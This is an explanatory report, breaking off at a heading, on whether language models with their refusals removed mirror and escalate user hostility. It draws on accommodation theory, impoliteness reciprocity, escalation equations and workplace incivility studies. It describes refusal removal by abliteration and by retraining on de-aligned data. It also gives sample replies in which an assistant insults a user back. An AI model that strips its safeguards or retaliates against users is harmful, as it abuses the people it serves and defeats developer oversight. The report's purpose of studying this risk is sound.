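# Hostility mirroring and escalation in language models with safety tuning removed

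## Background: how chat models are trained, and the argument under test

Hostility here means language that attacks the person addressed, through insults, threats, contempt or sarcasm. Hostility mirroring means answering an aggressive message with an aggressive reply, and a harsher message with a harsher one. Escalation means hostility that keeps rising from turn to turn. Large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from text that people wrote, including quarrels in which both patterns are familiar. Developers then train the models to stay polite and decline harmful requests, but for many models, anyone with a copy can undo part of that training. The question is whether a model stays polite after someone removes its refusals.

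A user might paste in a short program that crashes and ask for help. If the assistant suggests a fix and the program still crashes, the user might call the assistant a worthless idiot that cannot read ten lines of code. *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case like this, in which the request stays harmless throughout and only the user's treatment of the assistant gets worse.

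The assistant could keep working, posting a corrected line and ignoring the insult. It could set a boundary, for which Guey and colleagues give the sample wording "I can help, but I will not engage with insults". It could withdraw, with "I will leave the conversation here". Or it could insult the user back, for example by saying that the code was broken before any assistant touched it and that whoever typed it may be to blame. Only this last reply is hostile. Leaving may be cold and a boundary may hurt, but neither attacks the user. Guey and colleagues sorted replies by whether the assistant withdrew, stayed available, kept working or objected to the tone, with no category for returning an insult. A provoking user, whether a person or a script, keeps sending messages like the one about the worthless idiot, and the assistant faces the same choice each time.

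### From text prediction to an assistant

A language model computes one thing: given a stretch of text, how probable each possible next token is, a token being a word or a piece of one. To write a reply, software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes the probability of a whole text of $T$ tokens as a product:

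$$P(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

The text that comes before each token matters most for hostility. Each token of a reply depends on all of it, including the question about the code, the insult, and whatever the assistant has already written.

Pretraining sets these probabilities by adjusting the model's weights, the billions of numbers inside it, until the model predicts a huge body of text well, including books, news stories, code and forum threads. Predicting an argument on a forum means predicting how the people in it write, including when they are angry. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) makes the strong claim that continuing such a discussion "requires simulating the human participants", with their goals, writing styles and personalities.

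A base model is one that has had only pretraining. It continues text and has no settled habit of answering. Lambert compares a base model with a further-trained one on the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B continued with George W. Bush, then moved on to Jeb Bush, internet gambling law and the rights of plant breeders. Tülu 3 405B, which had further training, replied in two sentences with Bush's name and his dates in office.

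This further training, called post-training, comes in stages. In instruction tuning, the model learns from example conversations, usually by being trained to predict only the assistant's side. A base model, by contrast, has been trained to predict both sides of every argument in its training text. In preference tuning, people or other models compare two replies to the same message. A separate reward model learns to predict which reply they prefer, and reinforcement learning then makes preferred replies more probable and rejected ones less so. A courteous answer can be preferred to a sneering one containing the same code, so this stage can make the model more polite. A newer stage rewards answers that a program can check, mostly in mathematics and coding, and has less to do with tone.

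Safety tuning is the part of post-training that teaches a model to decline harmful requests and to stay civil. Developers have grouped these two goals together since before ChatGPT. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) wanted an assistant to be "helpful, honest, and harmless". Under "harmless", they listed that it should not be offensive and should politely refuse to help with a dangerous act.

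Post-training produces a character as much as a set of rules. Marks and colleagues describe a chat model as completing the next turn of a speaker called the Assistant, whose traits post-training refines. A tuned model plays this helpful, even-tempered character by default, and researchers can measure how far a model has moved from it. A prompt alone can produce a rough version of the character. Askell and colleagues placed 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words in total, before the user's question to a model without such tuning, and got a usable assistant. None of the conversations showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request, but the models still often avoided harmful behaviour.

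When a user insults a chat model, the model's input depends partly on the system prompt and the context window. The system prompt is a block of instructions from whoever runs the service, placed at the top of the conversation and normally hidden from the user. Lambert's example describes the model as a friendly chatbot that talks like a pirate; a business might ask for patience with rude customers. The context window is the maximum amount of text the model can process at once. On every turn the software supplies the conversation so far, with markers showing who wrote what, so an insult from the second turn and the assistant's answer to it are still in the input at the ninth. When a conversation outgrows the window, some of it must be left out. According to OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's description of how its models should behave, ChatGPT gives priority to keeping the newest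 and most relevant material.

### Open weights, and three ways to lack safety tuning

Some developers keep a model's weights on their own servers and sell access, while others publish the weights. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes open-weight releases as making a model's core parameters public, so that anyone can download the model, run it and build on it. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on Epoch AI's capability index. Someone who holds the weights also writes the system prompt, decides whether any filter checks the output, and can alter the weights.

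*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by 10a Labs, counts 3,471 original uncensored models published on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, between January 2024 and early March 2026. Other accounts repackaged each of them 2.4 times on average, usually in compressed formats that run on home computers. The survey also found 1,643 applications that use or recommend such models. General-purpose chatbots were the largest group, at 37 percent. So people hold conversations with these models, and some users will get angry.

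A model can lack safety tuning for quite different reasons.

- A base model never had any. Whether it continues an insult with another insult or with an apology depends on which one the preceding text makes more probable.
- A model retrained to comply has had further training on examples chosen to stop it declining requests. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of such models in cybercrime, separates training on toxic data, meant to make a model better at malicious content, from training on "de-aligned" data.
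- A model with its refusals deleted has had no new examples at all: someone has edited the weights to suppress an internal direction tied to refusing, a procedure known as abliteration. The aim is to leave the rest of the model as it was.

Retraining and deletion are both forms of refusal removal, and both produce what people call an uncensored model. The original model is the tuned model before refusal removal. A base model is neither an original model nor an uncensored one, because it had no refusals to remove.

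### The argument

The case for expecting trouble from uncensored models has four premises.

1. A model takes on the style of what it answers.
2. Hostility is part of that style.
3. In a tuned model, safety tuning holds this back.
4. Refusal removal takes out what holds it back.

Therefore a model with its refusals removed will mirror and escalate more than its original.

It is a tempting argument, and each step of it could fail separately.

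Convergence is the movement of one speaker's style towards another's. A model converges on a user's style only if changing the wording of a request moves the wording of the reply towards the user's way of writing. Next-token prediction does not guarantee this, because human-written text contains both angry replies to angry posts and apologetic replies from clerks to angry customers. A model trained on both has learnt what tends to follow anger, which need not resemble anger. A model that talks like a pirate because the system prompt asked for a pirate is following an instruction, which does not count as convergence. Developers do want some convergence. OpenAI's guidelines make a courteous, professional tone the default and let users shift it by their own tone. In one example, a user who opens with "yooooooooo" should get "Yo! What's up?", and "Hello! How can I assist you today?" is marked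 as too formal.

The argument then requires hostility to carry over with the rest of the style, as slang and brevity might. But a reply can become short, casual and even profane without attacking anybody. It can also echo the user's hostile words harmlessly, as when an assistant concedes a point by writing "you called my fix useless, and it was". The argument depends on mirroring, meaning that replies attack the user more as the user's messages grow more hostile. A count of rude words cannot by itself distinguish mirroring from echo. OpenAI's document shows how easily a change in tone can be confused with an attack on the user. It treats both a professional tone and the avoidance of condescension as guidelines, which contextual cues can override. For example, a request for a realistic pirate lifts the guideline against swearing. An insult is also a cue about tone, but users who insult an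 assistant are hardly asking to be insulted back.

The claim that safety tuning holds hostility back means that the same model would have insulted the user with the broken program if it had not been trained to be civil. But a model playing a helpful assistant might stay calm even without the tuning, because the helpful assistants in its training text stay calm. In that case, the tuning restrains nothing. Tuning might also have replaced the hostile reply rather than suppressed it. If post-training works mainly by refining a character, as Marks and colleagues propose, an even temper may simply be one of that character's traits, with no angrier character underneath. A system prompt that requires courtesy, or a filter outside the model, could also produce the calm replies attributed to the weights, so a fair test has to keep both the same for every model it compares.

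The argument depends mostly on the premise that removing refusals also weakens civility. Refusal removal targets replies that decline a request. Insulting a user back is neither a refusal nor help with anything dangerous, so a mechanism that only blocked harmful requests would not have prevented it. The premise holds only if refusal and civility depend on the same thing in the weights, or on things so entangled that an attack on one damages the other. Askell and colleagues listed the two under one term, but a shared definition doesn't show a shared mechanism. OpenAI gives them different priority, since no user or developer can override its rules against facilitating grave harm, while courtesy can vary with context. If a model retrained on toxic data abuses its users, it may have learnt to do so from that data, and the loss of its refusals may have had nothing to do with it.

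There is even a case for the opposite prediction, that the uncensored model could be more patient than the safety-tuned one. An assistant that withdraws is refusing to go on with what the user asked, and one that sets a boundary ("not until the insults stop") is doing nearly the same. A model that seldom refuses should therefore do both less often. Its likely replies to abuse are then to keep working or to insult back, and removing refusals is not in itself a reason to expect the insult.

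The conclusion compares a model before and after refusal removal, so testing it requires exposing both versions to the same provoking user. An uncensored model's swearing at people is little evidence for the conclusion if the original model swore at them too. The conclusion also covers escalation over a conversation, while the premises cover only one reply to one message. If a model exactly matched the hostility of each message, its hostility would stay constant as long as the user's did. For the exchange to escalate, either the user has to become more hostile in response to the assistant, or the hostility already in the context window has to add to the effect of the latest message. The second is at least possible in principle, because the model computes each reply from text that includes its own earlier insults.

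## Convergence, reciprocity and escalation

The argument's first premise, that a model takes on the style of what it answers, draws on research into how people adjust their speech to one another. Its conclusion, that hostility will increase over a conversation, also requires each side's hostility to raise the other's. Returning an insult goes beyond matching style but doesn't necessarily lead to escalation, since two people can trade insults for years without the quarrel getting worse.

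### How people adjust to each other

The social psychologist Howard Giles has worked since the 1970s on communication accommodation theory, which explains how, when and why people adjust their speech to the person they are talking to. *Accommodative Strategies as Core of the Theory* (Giles, 2016) describes a woman who temporarily could speak only in a whisper. People whispered back to her, although nothing was wrong with their own voices. This is called convergence, and it can be full or partial. Someone who speaks 100 words a minute may speed up to 200 when talking to a person who speaks at that rate, or only to 150.

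Divergence is a shift away from the other speaker's style. In a 1977 experiment by Richard Bourhis and Giles, an English-sounding voice asked people learning Welsh why they bothered with a "dying language with a dismal future". The learners answered in broader Welsh accents than they had used for a neutral question. Giles, Coupland and Coupland, in *Communication, context, and consequence*, add that one woman stayed silent for a while and then gently conjugated a rude verb into the microphone. A speaker can also keep to a default style, which Giles calls maintenance. When a woman in Montreal asked bilingual passers-by for directions in French, nearly half of the English speakers replied in English.

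*The "Dark Side" of CAT* (Giles, 2016) defines over-accommodation as behaviour that the listener perceives as overshooting what the conversation needs, as when young adults speak loudly, slowly and in simple words to healthy older people. A frail person may find being called "dear" caring, while an active person may find it demeaning, so we cannot tell from a transcript alone whether a speaker over-accommodated.

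On this theory, people who want approval converge because similarity tends to make them liked. In one study, speakers with a high need for approval moved further towards their partner's loudness and pauses than speakers with a low need. People who want to mark their distance diverge or deliberately keep their own way of speaking. People also adjust to be understood, which usually means converging, though a speaker may slow down to get a fast talker to slow down too. Over-accommodation often happens when a speaker wants to help but misjudges what the listener needs.

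Returning an insult is hard to classify as convergence or divergence. Giles and the Couplands suggest a scale of divergence that runs from a thicker accent through abrasive humour to verbal abuse and ending the conversation, so they treat abuse as a way for speakers to distance themselves. Yet a person who answers an insult with an insult sounds more like the other speaker. The theory deals with this by separating what speakers do with their language from what they want to achieve with it. Giles gives the example of mimicking someone to mock them, which converges in wording but diverges in purpose. The argument about uncensored models requires only mirroring in wording, which can be measured even though a model's purposes, if it has any, cannot.

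The theory gives little support to the idea that an assistant would mirror an angry user. Convergence often runs towards whoever has more power. In Taiwan, for example, salespeople converged on shoppers more than shoppers did on them. But people in different roles may get on better by sounding different. Giles describes a job applicant who wants to please an interviewer and so does not copy the interviewer's commanding, questioning manner. An assistant that stays calm with a furious customer is in much the same position.

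### A speaker with no evident motive

In *Communication accommodation theory*, Gallois, Ogay and Giles (2005) put motives, conscious or not, first among the theory's questions. A language model has no evident wish for approval or distance, so the first premise would be doubtful if convergence required a motive.

Film dialogue suggests that it may not. A scriptwriter who makes one character answer another gains no approval from either of them. Even so, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee (2011), in *Chameleons in imagined conversations*, found that characters in 617 films converged on all nine families of small grammatical words they counted, among them articles, prepositions and negations. They had 220,579 exchanges to work with. For each family $t$ and each pair of characters, they compared how often a reply contained such a word after a line that contained one with how often that character's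 replies to the same partner contained one at all:

$$\text{Conv}(t) = P(\text{reply has } t \mid \text{line has } t) - P(\text{reply has } t)$$

If a character used an article in 60 percent of all replies to a partner and 65 percent of replies to lines with an article, the score would be 0.05. A shared topic could account for part of the score, since people discussing the same thing use similar sentences. But the scores fell when the researchers paired a line with a later reply from the same conversation, so the line just before a reply had an effect beyond that of the topic.

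Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee conclude that people have come to expect convergence in conversation, and that writers reproduce it without getting anything in return. A model trained to predict what people write could learn the same regularity without any motive. The theory's account of when convergence should be strong or weak would not carry over to the model, because it depends on who wants something from whom. Preference tuning is perhaps a rough substitute for the approval motive, since it makes replies that people like more probable. If so, it should make a model more likely to match a user's slang or brevity and less likely to match insults.

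The same subtraction works for hostility if $t$ stands for "attacks the other person". A model that insults polite and rude users equally often then scores zero, because it is hostile but doesn't mirror. The formula ignores how harsh each insult is, and a high score for grammatical words would not predict the score for insults. In a pilot with 24 couples from romantic comedies, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee found that quarrelling couples converged more than others on articles and some pronouns but diverged on adverbs. The sample was too small for statistical significance, but the result is a reason not to assume that everything in a speaker's style converges or diverges together.

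### Repaying courtesy and insult

Linguists who study politeness have a more direct account of hostile replies. Culpeper and Tantucci (2021), in *The principle of (im)politeness reciprocity*, proposed that people in conversation feel "pressure to match the perceived or anticipated (im)politeness of other participants". In their bookkeeping metaphor, a polite request creates a credit that polite compliance balances, and an insult creates a debit that an equally impolite insult balances. The pressure is mainly moral, because people feel that they should return courtesy and that someone who insults them deserves an insult in return.

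Unlike convergence, reciprocity doesn't require a speaker to sound like the other person. Someone can retaliate for shouted abuse with one icy remark, for example. Reciprocity can also be delayed. *Reciprocity and epistemicity*, a later paper on the same principle, distinguishes immediate reciprocity, within the current exchange, from extended reciprocity, which depends on people's memory of how others have treated them and shows in phrases such as "you'll pay for this". A chat model could likewise retaliate for any insult still in its context window.

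People also keep revising what they count as rude. Lancaster University's *Contexts*, a web page on impoliteness research, reproduces graffiti from a library desk. One student wished everybody luck with their exams, another wrote obscene abuse underneath, and a third insulted the second. The third remark seems much milder than the abuse, partly because the abuse had already lowered the standard. Similarly, someone who rates a conversation's hostility while reading from the beginning may score a late insult lower than the same insult read alone, and could miss escalation as a result.

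*Can ChatGPT reciprocate impoliteness?*, which applies the principle to a chat model, treats a refusal to return an insult as a "meaningful departure" that depends on the principle. A person who visibly takes the moral high ground relies on others knowing that a counter-insult was due. Since retaliation and restraint both fit the principle, it is hard to refute with any one conversation, but it can still be wrong about what people usually do. Culpeper and Tantucci found that matching was by far the most common pattern in exchanges built around requests. There was little evidence for impoliteness until *Impoliteness reciprocity online* (Culpeper, Tantucci and Field, 2025) compared online with face-to-face interactions and found that the principle applied equally well to impoliteness and politeness in both settings.

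Treating a chat model's polite reply to abuse as a meaningful departure assumes that the model resisted some pressure to be hostile, as a person does when holding back an insult. A model that answers abuse with a corrected line of code may have had no such pressure, which is the same doubt raised about the third premise. More polite output can't resolve that doubt, so someone has to change the model and see whether insults appear.

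### Six responses to one insult

Suppose again that the user's program still crashes and the user calls the assistant a worthless idiot that cannot read ten lines of code. The table gives a possible reply of each kind.

| Response | Defining feature | Possible reply | Attack on the user? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Echo | Repeats the hostile words without aiming them at the user | "You called my fix worthless, and it did crash. Change line 4." | No |
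| Convergence | Moves towards the user's style | "Yep, line 4's broken. Use this." | Only if it includes hostility |
| Reciprocity | Pays back about what it received | "It takes an idiot to break a program in ten lines." | Yes |
| Escalation | Rises from turn to turn | A jibe at the third turn, open contempt by the sixth | Yes, and increasingly |
| Agreement | Accepts the angry user's verdict | "You're right, I'm useless at this." | No |
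| Withdrawal | Leaves the exchange | "I'm stopping here." | No |

The counter-insult in the table does not by itself show mirroring. The same assistant would also have to give a milder reply to a milder complaint.

A program that searches for insults can easily mistake agreement with a user for hostility towards them. If the assistant answers a harsh message with "I'm useless at this", the program would flag the reply, even though the assistant is insulting itself. It would also flag a reply that agrees with an angry user that a colleague is an idiot, which is hostile to the colleague but not to the user. A model that flatters its users might produce a lot of such language without ever attacking them.

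Polite sarcasm causes the opposite error, because a hostile reply may contain no rude words. A user who has just sent a string of abuse will recognize the sarcasm in "Thank you for such a careful bug report". *Can ChatGPT reciprocate impoliteness?* explains most sarcasm as a clash between a polite formula and its surroundings, as in "thank you … for ruining my day". Such a reply counts as hostility because it expresses contempt at the user's expense. It reciprocates the user's hostility but hardly converges with the user's style, since the user was crude and the reply is courteous on its surface. Raters should not assume that it is mild, because in a small study by Culpeper, people tended to judge impoliteness worse when it departed from the conventional formulas.

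A quoted insult can also be an attack. The reply "'Cannot read ten lines', from someone who cannot write them" repeats the user's words as closely as the echo in the table does, but uses them against the user. People often reuse each other's words when they retaliate, for example by answering "you stupid idiot" with "no, you stupid idiot".

Friendly insults are even harder to interpret. Lancaster University's page describes a guest who misread a party's 17.00 start time and arrived at seven in the evening. His host called him a "silly bugger", and he took no offence. If a user calls the assistant a muppet and it replies "muppet yourself", it has converged on the user's style without hostility, provided both remarks are jokes. The page also warns that people often react to the rude words and overlook the context that should excuse them.

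An assistant can also offend by being too soothing. "I can hear that you're upset, so let's take a deep breath and look at line 4 together" might well infuriate a programmer. Culpeper's informants used the label "patronising" most often when describing events that had offended them. But a reply is not hostile just because it offends the user. Unless the reply conveys contempt, over-accommodation counts as something that makes users angrier, like another crash.

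These definitions differ most from accommodation theory on withdrawal. Giles and the Couplands place ending the conversation at the extreme of their scale, beyond verbal abuse, whereas under these definitions it is not hostility.

### The loop between two speakers

Reciprocity by itself leaves open whether a quarrel grows. Deng, Wang and colleagues, in *Culture and patterns of reciprocity*, contrast theories in which reciprocity intensifies over time with theories in which people simply repay in kind. Two short equations can produce both. Let $u$ be the hostility of the user's message, $r$ the hostility of the assistant's reply, and $u'$ the hostility of the user's next message:

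$$r = c + d \cdot u, \qquad u' = a + b \cdot r$$

The constant $c$ is how hostile the assistant is to a perfectly civil message. The assistant's gain, $d$, is how much the hostility of its reply rises for each added unit of hostility in the message it answers. Mirroring means that $d$ is above zero. For the user, $a$ is how hostile they would be to a perfectly civil assistant, perhaps because the program keeps crashing, and $b$ is their gain.

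Putting the first equation into the second gives the user's hostility from one message to the next:

$$u' = (a + b \cdot c) + (b \cdot d) \cdot u$$

Each round multiplies the existing hostility by $b \cdot d$ and adds a fixed amount. If $b \cdot d$ is below 1, the carried-over part shrinks each time and hostility settles where $u' = u$, at

$$u^* = \frac{a + b \cdot c}{1 - b \cdot d}$$

If $b \cdot d$ is above 1, hostility grows without limit once anything starts the quarrel. At exactly 1, it rises by a fixed amount every round.

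In this example, an annoyed user ($a = 1$) overreacts slightly ($b = 1.2$), and the assistant is never rude first ($c = 0$). The user's opening message has a hostility of 1. The table shows the hostility of the user's messages for three values of the assistant's gain.

| Assistant's gain $d$ | $b \cdot d$ | 1st message | 2nd | 3rd | 5th | 10th | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
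| 0.8 | 0.96 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 4.6 | 8.4 | 25 |
| 0.9 | 1.08 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 3.2 | 5.9 | 14.5 | No limit |

Whether an exchange escalates depends on both the assistant's gain and the user's. An assistant with a gain of 0.9 makes each reply a tenth milder than the message it answers, but the exchange still escalates if the user adds more hostility than the assistant removes. An assistant with a gain of 1.5 replies with more hostility than it receives, but if the user's gain is only 0.5, the product is 0.75 and the exchange settles. A model's replies alone are therefore not enough to classify it as "escalating".

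In the middle row, where the gain is 0.8, hostility has a ceiling, but after ten messages it has risen only about a third of the way there and is still climbing. With only ten turns, experimenters would have trouble telling this quarrel from one with no ceiling.

Refusal removal might change the constant $c$ and leave $d$ alone. With the gain at 0.5, raising $c$ from 0 to 1 makes the user's hostility settle at 5.5 instead of 2.5. Users would have a much worse time with such a model, but it would mirror their hostility no more than before, and no value of $c$ can stop the exchange from settling.

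The equations are a turn-by-turn version of a much older pair that Lewis Fry Richardson wrote to describe an arms race between two nations. Smith argues in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* that Richardson's equations specify very little, which is both their strength and their weakness. They fit many kinds of action and reaction, but nobody can test them without first deciding what the quantities stand for. Here that means choosing a scale for hostility. A toxicity score, which is a classifier's estimate from 0 to 1 of the probability that a text is toxic, is a poor choice because a text that is clearly but only mildly rude can score close to 1. The score also has a maximum, so hostility that kept growing would appear to level off. The product $b \cdot d$ is less sensitive to the choice of scale than either gain alone. If a rater doubled every score for the assistant's replies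 and left the user's alone, $d$ would double and $b$ would halve, so the prediction about escalation would stay the same.

Linear models of escalation are a simplification, because real users run out of insults, get bored or close the window. In *Mathematics of marital conflict*, Cook, Tyson and colleagues modelled married couples with nonlinear equations that give each spouse a set point, an influence on the other, and an emotional inertia that carries a mood from one moment to the next. Inertia also matters for chat models, because a model's own earlier insults stay in its context window.

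### What a scripted provoker measures

Many tests of hostile exchanges replace the person with a script of abusive messages written in advance. The assistant's replies cannot affect these messages, so $b$ drops out and only the first equation remains. The experimenter can then find $d$ by sending messages at two levels of hostility and dividing the difference in hostility between the replies by the difference between the messages.

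This is a clean way to compare a model with its uncensored version, but the results are easy to misread. Suppose the script's hostility rises through 1, 2, 3 and 4. A model with a gain of 0.5 and $c = 0$ will answer at 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2. Its hostility quadruples, which would look alarming on a graph, but the script caused the whole increase. With the user from the table, the same model would end in a stable quarrel at 2.5. Now suppose that refusal removal raised the gain from 0.5 to 0.7. That would confirm the argument's claim about mirroring, but with the same user $b \cdot d$ would be 0.84, so the quarrel would become more hostile and settle at 6.25 instead of spiraling.

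Whether a real exchange would keep escalating depends partly on how people answer a rude model, which a scripted user cannot show. Hostility stops settling when the model's gain reaches $1/b$, where $b$ is the user's gain, so the threshold is about 0.83 for a user with $b = 1.2$. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (Blevins, 2026) found that people adapt their wording to ChatGPT about as much as to other people, but it did not measure hostility.

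A script can do one more useful thing if it holds its hostility constant. The first equation then predicts a flat line of replies. If the replies get harsher anyway, something in the conversation is accumulating, and the simplest way to represent it is to add a share $m$ of the assistant's previous hostility to each new reply:

$$r_t = c + d \cdot u_t + m \cdot r_{t-1}$$

With $c = 0$, a gain of $d = 0.5$, $m = 0.5$ and a script fixed at 2, the replies rise from 1 to 1.5 to 1.75 and approach 2. Against a live user, the exchange now settles only if $b \cdot d + m$ is below 1. For the user with $b = 1.2$ the sum is 1.1, so a gain of 0.5 is no longer low enough for the exchange to settle.

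## How hostility escalates between people

Research on human quarrels is relevant both to how users react to a rude chat model and to the arguments the model learnt from. It comes mostly from workplaces, laboratories and comment sections, and it gives weaker support than one might expect to the idea that two people's hostility keeps increasing in response to each other.

### The incivility spiral

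In 1999 the management researchers Andersson and Pearson proposed that small acts of rudeness at work can set off a spiral. As Cortina, Hershcovis and Clancy summarize the theory in *The Embodiment of Insult*, one employee is rude, a colleague is rude back, and the exchange gets worse until an insult passes a tipping point and provokes vengeful aggression. The rudeness studied in this research is minor and its intent is unclear, as when someone interrupts a colleague, so a spiral can begin with behaviour too mild to count as an attack.

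Equations with a fixed gain don't describe a tipping point. In the spiral, a remark that got a shrug on Monday might get a threat on Friday. Researchers who ended their experiment on Thursday would measure a low gain and miss the threat.

Andersson and Pearson called the progression to deliberate harm "relatively infrequent" and described "points of departure", where the target ignores the rudeness, reinterprets it, leaves, or forgives someone who apologizes. Cortina and colleagues argue that later researchers focused on the spiral and neglected these exits, although people seem to take them most of the time. In a study of three organizations, over 70 percent of targets ignored rude treatment or put up with it. In another, targets ignored or avoided the offender in over 70 percent of incidents. In a poll of 800 people in seventeen industries, nearly two-thirds of targets had lost work time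 trying to avoid the person who had been rude to them. People who avoid a colleague may also retaliate, but together these figures suggest that retaliation is a minority response.

Restraint at work often makes sense because targets may have to work with the offender, or report to them, for years. But employees who avoided the offender also reported more emotional exhaustion. Someone who insults a chat model risks neither a career nor a friendship, so these figures may overstate how patient people would be with a rude assistant.

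The largest body of evidence seems at first to contradict them. In *An Eye for an Eye?*, Greco, Whitson and colleagues (2019) combined 246 samples covering 96,930 people. They sorted bad behaviour at work into minor (such as incivility), moderate (such as bullying) and severe (such as violence), and calculated how closely one person's behaviour correlated with another's response. The table gives the correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

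| Initial behaviour | Minor response | Moderate response | Severe response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| Moderate | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Severe | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.59 |

In every row the highest figure is for a response of the same severity, though the differences in the top row were not statistically significant. Moderate behaviour was also more closely associated with severe responses than with minor ones, which is consistent with an escalating spiral. Greco and colleagues conclude that people mostly return bad behaviour in kind, and that escalation is nearly as common.

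These correlations can be high even if most people never retaliate. Suppose 5 percent of people who are treated well insult a colleague, and 25 percent of people who are treated badly do. Worse treatment then goes with more insults, although three-quarters of the badly treated people insulted no one. A correlation also measures how consistently two things rise together, not the gain, which is how harsh a reply is relative to the provocation. Replies that were always half as harsh as the provocation would correlate with it perfectly.

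Greco and colleagues also counted avoidance and absence from work, which this report defines as withdrawal, as minor responses. Part of the top-left figure may therefore come from people who stayed away without attacking anyone. Most of the data came from surveys, not experiments, so it is unclear whether abusive supervisors provoke misconduct or react to it.

### Following a quarrel from one meeting to the next

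*Episodes of incivility between subordinates and supervisors* (Meier and Gross, 2015) tested the spiral more directly. For two weeks, Swiss employees filled in a short form after every interaction with their supervisor, rating the supervisor's behaviour and their own from very civil (1) to very uncivil (7). The final data covered 114 employees and 1,449 interactions. If people retaliate, an employee whose supervisor was ruder than usual should be ruder than usual in their next interaction.

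Meier and Gross found no such effect across all the interactions, which were 16.5 hours apart on average. They then looked only at pairs of interactions on the same day. When the next interaction followed immediately, each extra point of rudeness from the supervisor predicted 0.27 points more from the employee. With a four-hour gap, the increase was only 0.03 points, and the effect was statistically reliable only for gaps under about 2.4 hours. Because Meier and Gross ran the same-day analysis after finding no effect in the full data, another study should replicate the result before anyone relies on it heavily.

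The employee's 0.27 is roughly a gain, well below 1. The supervisors' gain seemed to be about zero, because an employee's rudeness did not predict the supervisor's behaviour at the next meeting, so a quarrel with those two gains would not escalate. Meier and Gross doubted that supervisors never retaliate, and suggested that they might do so within the same conversation, where the diary could not show who was rude first. Within a conversation, the two ratings correlated at 0.72. That could reflect rapid retaliation, but the employee supplied both ratings, and a tense subject could have made both people rude.

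A chat with an assistant is usually one conversation with seconds between turns, so escalation would happen within the kind of short exchange that the diary did not capture. People also calm down with time, whereas an insult in a model's context window stays unchanged.

Tiredness made employees more likely to retaliate. The same-day effect was 0.34 on days when they started work exhausted and 0.19 on days when they felt fresher. Having good self-control in general made no difference. Lab Manager's *In the Workplace, Incivility Begets Incivility, New Study Shows* describes a related study by Chris Rosen and colleagues, who questioned and tested 70 employees three times a day for ten workdays. Experiencing rudeness left people mentally fatigued, which reduced their self-control, and they were rude to others later that day. This is a form of escalation, but it involves little revenge, and a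 tired person may well snap at someone uninvolved in the original insult. Greco and colleagues likewise found little difference between responses aimed at the offender and responses aimed at someone else. A user who is angry after a bad meeting may therefore start a quarrel that the assistant did nothing to cause.

### When both sides think they are only matching

Shergill, Bays and colleagues found that people can escalate even when they are trying not to (*Two Eyes for an Eye*, 2003). In their experiment, a motor pressed one person's left index finger with a force of 0.25 newtons, about the weight of 25 grams. That person then pressed a second person's left index finger for three seconds, with instructions to use exactly the force they had just felt. The second person had the same instructions, and neither knew what the other had been told.

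The force rose by an average of 38 percent on each turn, so it nearly doubled over a full round of two turns. After eight turns it had increased by 3.2 newtons, to more than ten times the starting force. The rise was significant in all six pairs. No one was angry, and each person could sincerely have said that the other was pushing harder.

To find the cause, Shergill and colleagues tested twelve more people individually. A motor pressed on each person's left finger, and the person then tried to reproduce the force by pressing that finger with their right one. They consistently pressed too hard. They were much more accurate when they controlled the motor with a joystick, although the left finger received the same kind of pressure. They pressed too hard because the brain predicts what a movement will feel like and turns down the resulting sensation, by about half in this experiment. A joystick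 removes the usual link between movement and pressure, so the brain doesn't turn the sensation down.

The joystick result links the error to touch and to direct movement of the hand. Someone typing an insult feels none of its force, so the experiment does not show that people find their own remarks milder than they are. People do seem to misjudge slights in other ways. Scientific American's *How Conflicts Escalate* reports University of Chicago research in which people punished selfishness more than they rewarded generosity, even when the selfishness was an illusion. If people overreact to bad treatment and underreact to good, quarrels could escalate while exchanges of favours fade.

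### Threats, and what interrupts them

Negotiators often threaten each other on purpose. *Strategic Use of Interests, Rights, and Power to Resolve Disputes* (Lytle, Brett and Shapiro, 1999) distinguishes three things people in a dispute can talk about: interests, rights and power. If a builder and a client disagree over a bill, "What would you need to finish by June?" is about interests, "The contract says 30 days" appeals to rights, and "Pay me or I walk off the site" appeals to power. Lytle and colleagues found that when both sides respond to talk of rights and power in kind, disputes tend to end in one-sided results.

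The same researchers had recorded and transcribed a simulated dispute for a study published in 1998. According to *The Need to Standardly Assess How Dispute-resolvers Reach Agreement*, they found that agreements served both sides better when people talked more about interests and less about rights or power. They also concluded that a threat did less damage when the speaker combined it with a remark about interests. The builder might say "I'll have to stop work if you can't pay, but I'd like to find a schedule that suits us both", which gives the other side something to answer besides the threat.

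An assistant that objects to an insult and posts the corrected line of code in the same message is using much the same combination. It may not calm users as it calms negotiators, though. The people in the simulation had a settlement to reach, which gave them a reason to respond to the friendlier half of the message, and a user who only wants to vent may not have one. The finding also needs replicating, since the later paper reports no known attempt to do so.

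The cost of escalating also affects whether aggression provokes more aggression. *Does Aggression Deter or Invite Reciprocal Behavior* describes two experiments that varied how much it cost people to increase their power to coerce a partner. Aggression was predicted to deter people when that cost was high but not when it was low. The results supported the prediction at high and low cost but not at medium cost. Escalating against a chat model is closest to the low-cost condition, since typing a harsher insult takes very little effort.

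### Quarrels between strangers online

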